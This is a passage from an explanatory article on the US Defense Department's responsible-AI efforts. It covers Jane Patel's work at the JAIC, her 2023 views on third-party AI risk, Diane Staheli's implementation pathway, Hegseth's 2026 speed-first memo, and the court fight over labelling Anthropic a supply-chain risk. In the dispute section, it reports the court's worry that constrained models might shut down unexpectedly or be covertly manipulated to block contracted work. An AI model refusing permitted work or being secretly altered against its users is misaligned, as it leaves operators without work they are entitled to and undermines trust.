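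Testing used this way fits the case for early checks, because a vendor that gets an answer in the first round can fix a fault before it becomes expensive. Patel and Pinelis both told FedScoop that strong testing was one way the department could lead in the ethical use of AI. But Pinelis said that few JAIC programs were mature enough to have gone through every type of test, and Mulchandani, then the acting director, said that people were still doing much of the testing by hand.

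Pinelis also said that the department would not move toward broader uses of AI "until we've figured out how we can quantify and test" for the principles. Route Fifty took her to mean uses beyond making tedious work more efficient. On this account, ethics can delay adoption as well as help it. That is hard to reconcile, at least in the short run, with Patel's statement that ethics is not meant to slow things down, because any serious check will sometimes cause delay. The two are compatible over a longer period if commanders refuse to rely on untested systems, because a system that skipped a slow test would sit unused anyway.

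The gate was probably never closed across the whole department. In December 2020, four months after Pinelis spoke, an AI program helped steer the radar of a U-2 spy plane and navigate the aircraft on a flight from a California air base. According to Defense Daily, Groen told reporters in June 2021 that the armed services developed or led most AI for specific systems, while the JAIC concentrated on helping commanders make decisions. The JAIC was also supposed to ensure that the services met ethical standards, but it did not build most of their systems and could not easily hold them back.

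Hicks also moved ahead before the ethics work was finished. On June 22, 2021, four months before her own deadline for a finished responsible AI strategy, she announced a program to speed up the use of data and AI, with teams for all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in the field.

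## What has she said since leaving, and what became of the work?

Patel left the JAIC on October 1, 2021, and announced her departure on LinkedIn that day, MeriTalk reported. She wrote that her work had covered "workplace, acquisition, policy, and international dialogues" and had given her the chance to work with industry and allies. She called it her "responsibility and privilege to elevate the dialogue on Responsible AI" and wrote that there was "still much more to do." In the passages reporters quoted, she did not claim to have changed how the department built or bought any particular system.

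The biggest piece of unfinished work was the guidance on applying the principles, which FedScoop reported Patel had concentrated on drafting. She left three weeks before Hicks's deadline for the finished strategy.

Nextgov's *DOD Searches for a Responsible AI Lead as the Conflict Landscape Evolves* (2021) found few details about why Patel had left. The Pentagon was advertising her job at the time and would not say whether anyone was filling in. Its press secretary, John Kirby, said the defense secretary wanted to advance AI "ethically and responsibly" and was comfortable that the experts already at the Pentagon could continue the work. Patel joined Comcast as vice president for government and external affairs, a job that involved working with state and local governments to expand broadband, according to FedScoop's *Former Department of Defense head of AI ethics joins Comcast*.

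### Her answer on third-party AI

Patel has made one substantial statement on responsible AI since leaving, a written answer for a panel of 18 experts that MIT Sloan Management Review ran with the consulting firm BCG. The organizers asked for reactions to the claim that responsible AI programs "effectively address the risks of third-party AI tools," meaning tools that an organization gets from someone else. Patel chose "strongly disagree," according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Her answer is undated but almost certainly comes from the first half of 2023, because the panel opened that year's research and BCG (2023) announced the resulting survey report on June 20.

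She began by writing that the programs were "still nascent." She wrote that how well a program works depends on the organization's structure, policies, expertise, staff and resources, which affect one another and may be at different stages. She then gave two reasons why using a tool from outside makes this more difficult.

One was interoperability between a supplier's program and its customer's. Both may have tools, documents and oversight meant for the same problem but use them differently, so someone has to reconcile the two. For instance, a hospital that buys software for reading scans might find that the vendor tested for bias across age groups, while the hospital's rules call for tests by sex and ethnicity. The hospital then cannot complete its own review.

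Her other reason was what she called sustainability. Technology and regulations change, so a customer needs ways to "continue to evaluate, update, and integrate" the tool after buying it.

The first reason is close to what she had said about defense contractors in May 2021, when she extended "interoperability" to cover culture, processes and principles. She was then asking how the department and its suppliers could align, and by 2023 she thought organizations in general had failed to do so. Her emphasis on upkeep after a purchase is new in her reported remarks about suppliers, although the department's reliability principle already required testing throughout a system's life. She discussed only the risks to the buyer, which the organizers had asked about, and did not repeat her earlier point that suppliers need assurance about the customer. She named no organization, so her answer should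 not be taken as a judgment of the Pentagon in particular.

Half of the panel agreed or strongly agreed with the statement that Patel rejected, but the panelists disagreed less than this split suggests. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI at Risk*, some panelists described what organizations do and others what they ought to do. Philip Dawson of Armilla AI agreed with the statement but also wrote that many companies do not properly assess the AI they buy. Linda Leopold, head of responsible AI at H&M, disagreed because in her experience the programs concentrate on tools built in-house.

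BCG's survey of 1,240 respondents found that 53% of organizations relied entirely on third-party AI, and that third-party tools accounted for 55% of AI failures. This suggests that a responsible AI program limited to in-house tools would miss many failures. It does not show that third-party tools fail more often than in-house ones, because so many organizations use only third-party tools.

Patel also spoke to Kersting on *One Mic Stand*, a Pittsburgh technology podcast, about Comcast's work on internet access. The Responsible AI Institute's website has a page with her name on it but gives no role, date or statement. Searches up to December 2026 found no later public comment by her on military AI, including on the department's change of policy that year or its dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

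### The plan her successor finished

Diane Staheli became chief of responsible AI at the JAIC's successor, the CDAO, in the spring of 2022. She came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she had led research groups, and had worked with the JAIC when it was starting up. Within weeks she saw the guidance through to publication as the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, roughly eight months after Hicks's deadline.

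The pathway set out tasks and assigned responsibility for them. In *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, an interview by the CDAO's own publicity staff, Staheli said it had been important to be "extremely specific in defining the actions" needed. The CDAO would coordinate the work, and the Responsible AI Working Council that Hicks had created would help govern it. Staheli does not mention Patel there, but much of her list continues what Patel's team had begun: tools for developers and program managers, a curriculum for the whole department, and changes to purchasing.

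Staheli added plans to measure both whether offices had completed their tasks and "if our work is having an impact." The JAIC had published no evidence of impact for the Champions course. Staheli's team was collecting data for an inventory of the department's AI, and one of the pathway's tasks was to define performance measures. She expected to need a year of data before she could analyze the results. She also promised a first usable set of tools within a year. That plan led to a Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO listed on its website on November 14, 2023.

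### Speed first

The program outlasted the change of administration in January 2025, at least on paper. An organization chart dated February 13 still included a Responsible AI unit (CDAO, 2025). Shinego's *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security* paraphrases Bianca Herlory, the Joint Staff's AI lead, as saying at a Washington panel that year that new federal guidance on adopting AI fitted the department's existing emphasis on innovation "balanced with rigorous safety and ethical standards."

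Meanwhile, leaders and technical staff were leaving the CDAO, the office behind the program, some through the administration's workforce cuts. One unnamed official told DefenseScoop that the office was "clearly in crisis." In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the undersecretary for research and engineering. Its head had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The change probably mattered for responsible AI, because Hicks had been deputy secretary when she set her deadlines.

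Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a sharper change on January 9, 2026, in a strategy memo published by the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department has also been called since September 2025. He wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." In the heading of the memo's section on responsible AI, he rejected "utopian idealism" in favor of "hard-nosed realism." In that section, he banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and called for models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. He gave the department 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

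| Issue | Patel's years | Hegseth's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Staff should understand AI ethics before the department issues policy | Troops should have the latest models within 30 days of public release |
| Suppliers' own ethics rules | A difference to work through with each supplier | Unacceptable if they limit lawful military uses |
| Testing | A requirement throughout a system's life, under the reliability principle | A possible "blocker"; a new board may waive requirements that are not in statute |
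| Measures of success | None published for the training or the ethics tools | Speed of deployment, amount of use and effect on missions |

Hegseth didn't repeal or mention the five principles in his memo, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his directives. Because the principles are department policy, a testing requirement that rests on them alone may now be open to a waiver. The 30-day target also leaves little time for the repeated evaluation that Patel recommended to buyers in 2023. Hegseth argues that speed is necessary to compete with other countries' militaries. If an opponent is fielding better AI every few months, holding a model in review for a year could also lead to deaths.

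Heather Roff, who was the principles' primary author for the Defense Innovation Board, was unsure of their status. She told WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* that "equitable" might have become a "hot button word." She said the principle had been about mathematical bias, such as software that consistently skews pay raises in a way nobody intended. Hegseth's demand for objective models could arguably require a check for the same bias.

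### The dispute with Anthropic

Within weeks, the new contract language led to a test of Patel's 2021 claim that suppliers need assurance about how the department will use what they build. Anthropic's Claude was the first of the most advanced commercial models to run on the government's classified networks, according to a DefenseScoop report on the lawsuit (Vincent, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contract language against two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Anthropic therefore already had a written assurance, which the department wanted removed.

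| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept "all lawful uses" by February 27 |
| February 26 | Anthropic refused |
| February 27 | Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk |
| March 3 | Hegseth made the formal determination |
| March 6 | The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
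| August | A federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law |
| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. The appeals court's majority accepted this, citing the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges also found it reasonable to fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department thought its contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In the San Francisco case, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous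 and opaque" that the department had limited ability to evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). If so, the department would have trouble meeting its own traceability principle with any supplier's model.

Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It did not object to military work in general, and Amodei said the country had to defend itself against adversaries such as China and Russia. The company called the designation retaliation for its views on AI safety and said it had lost billions of dollars in business. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, agreed that the government had unlawfully retaliated. The majority in Washington rejected that claim.

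The dispute supports part of what Patel said. Anthropic, an important supplier, cared enough about how the military used its product to risk the relationship by insisting that the contract exclude two purposes. But the five principles do not exclude those purposes, so even following them faithfully might not have satisfied the company.

The department also found other suppliers, which is evidence against the stronger claim that it cannot get advanced AI without such assurances. The journalist Steven Levy told WBUR that OpenAI had signed a contract to replace Claude and that xAI appeared to have been cleared for classified work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. But we can't tell from the fact that OpenAI signed a contract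 what assurances it asked for or received.

Losing a supplier also hurt adoption. Levy said people in the military considered Claude more reliable than xAI's model, and the military reportedly used Claude in strikes on Iran a day after Hegseth announced the designation. The department had to replace software that its staff were using in a war. Hegseth's supporters could answer that this dependence was the reason not to let a supplier set limits, and that it was better to discover it before a larger conflict.

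Seventeen former national security officials took the opposite view in a brief filed on October 20. They warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" by letting the government punish any company that fell out of favor. They also wrote that the department had not explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance. If they are right about the effect on contractors, companies with concerns may avoid military work or keep quiet, and the department would learn of those concerns later, if at all. The full court may overturn the ruling. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.
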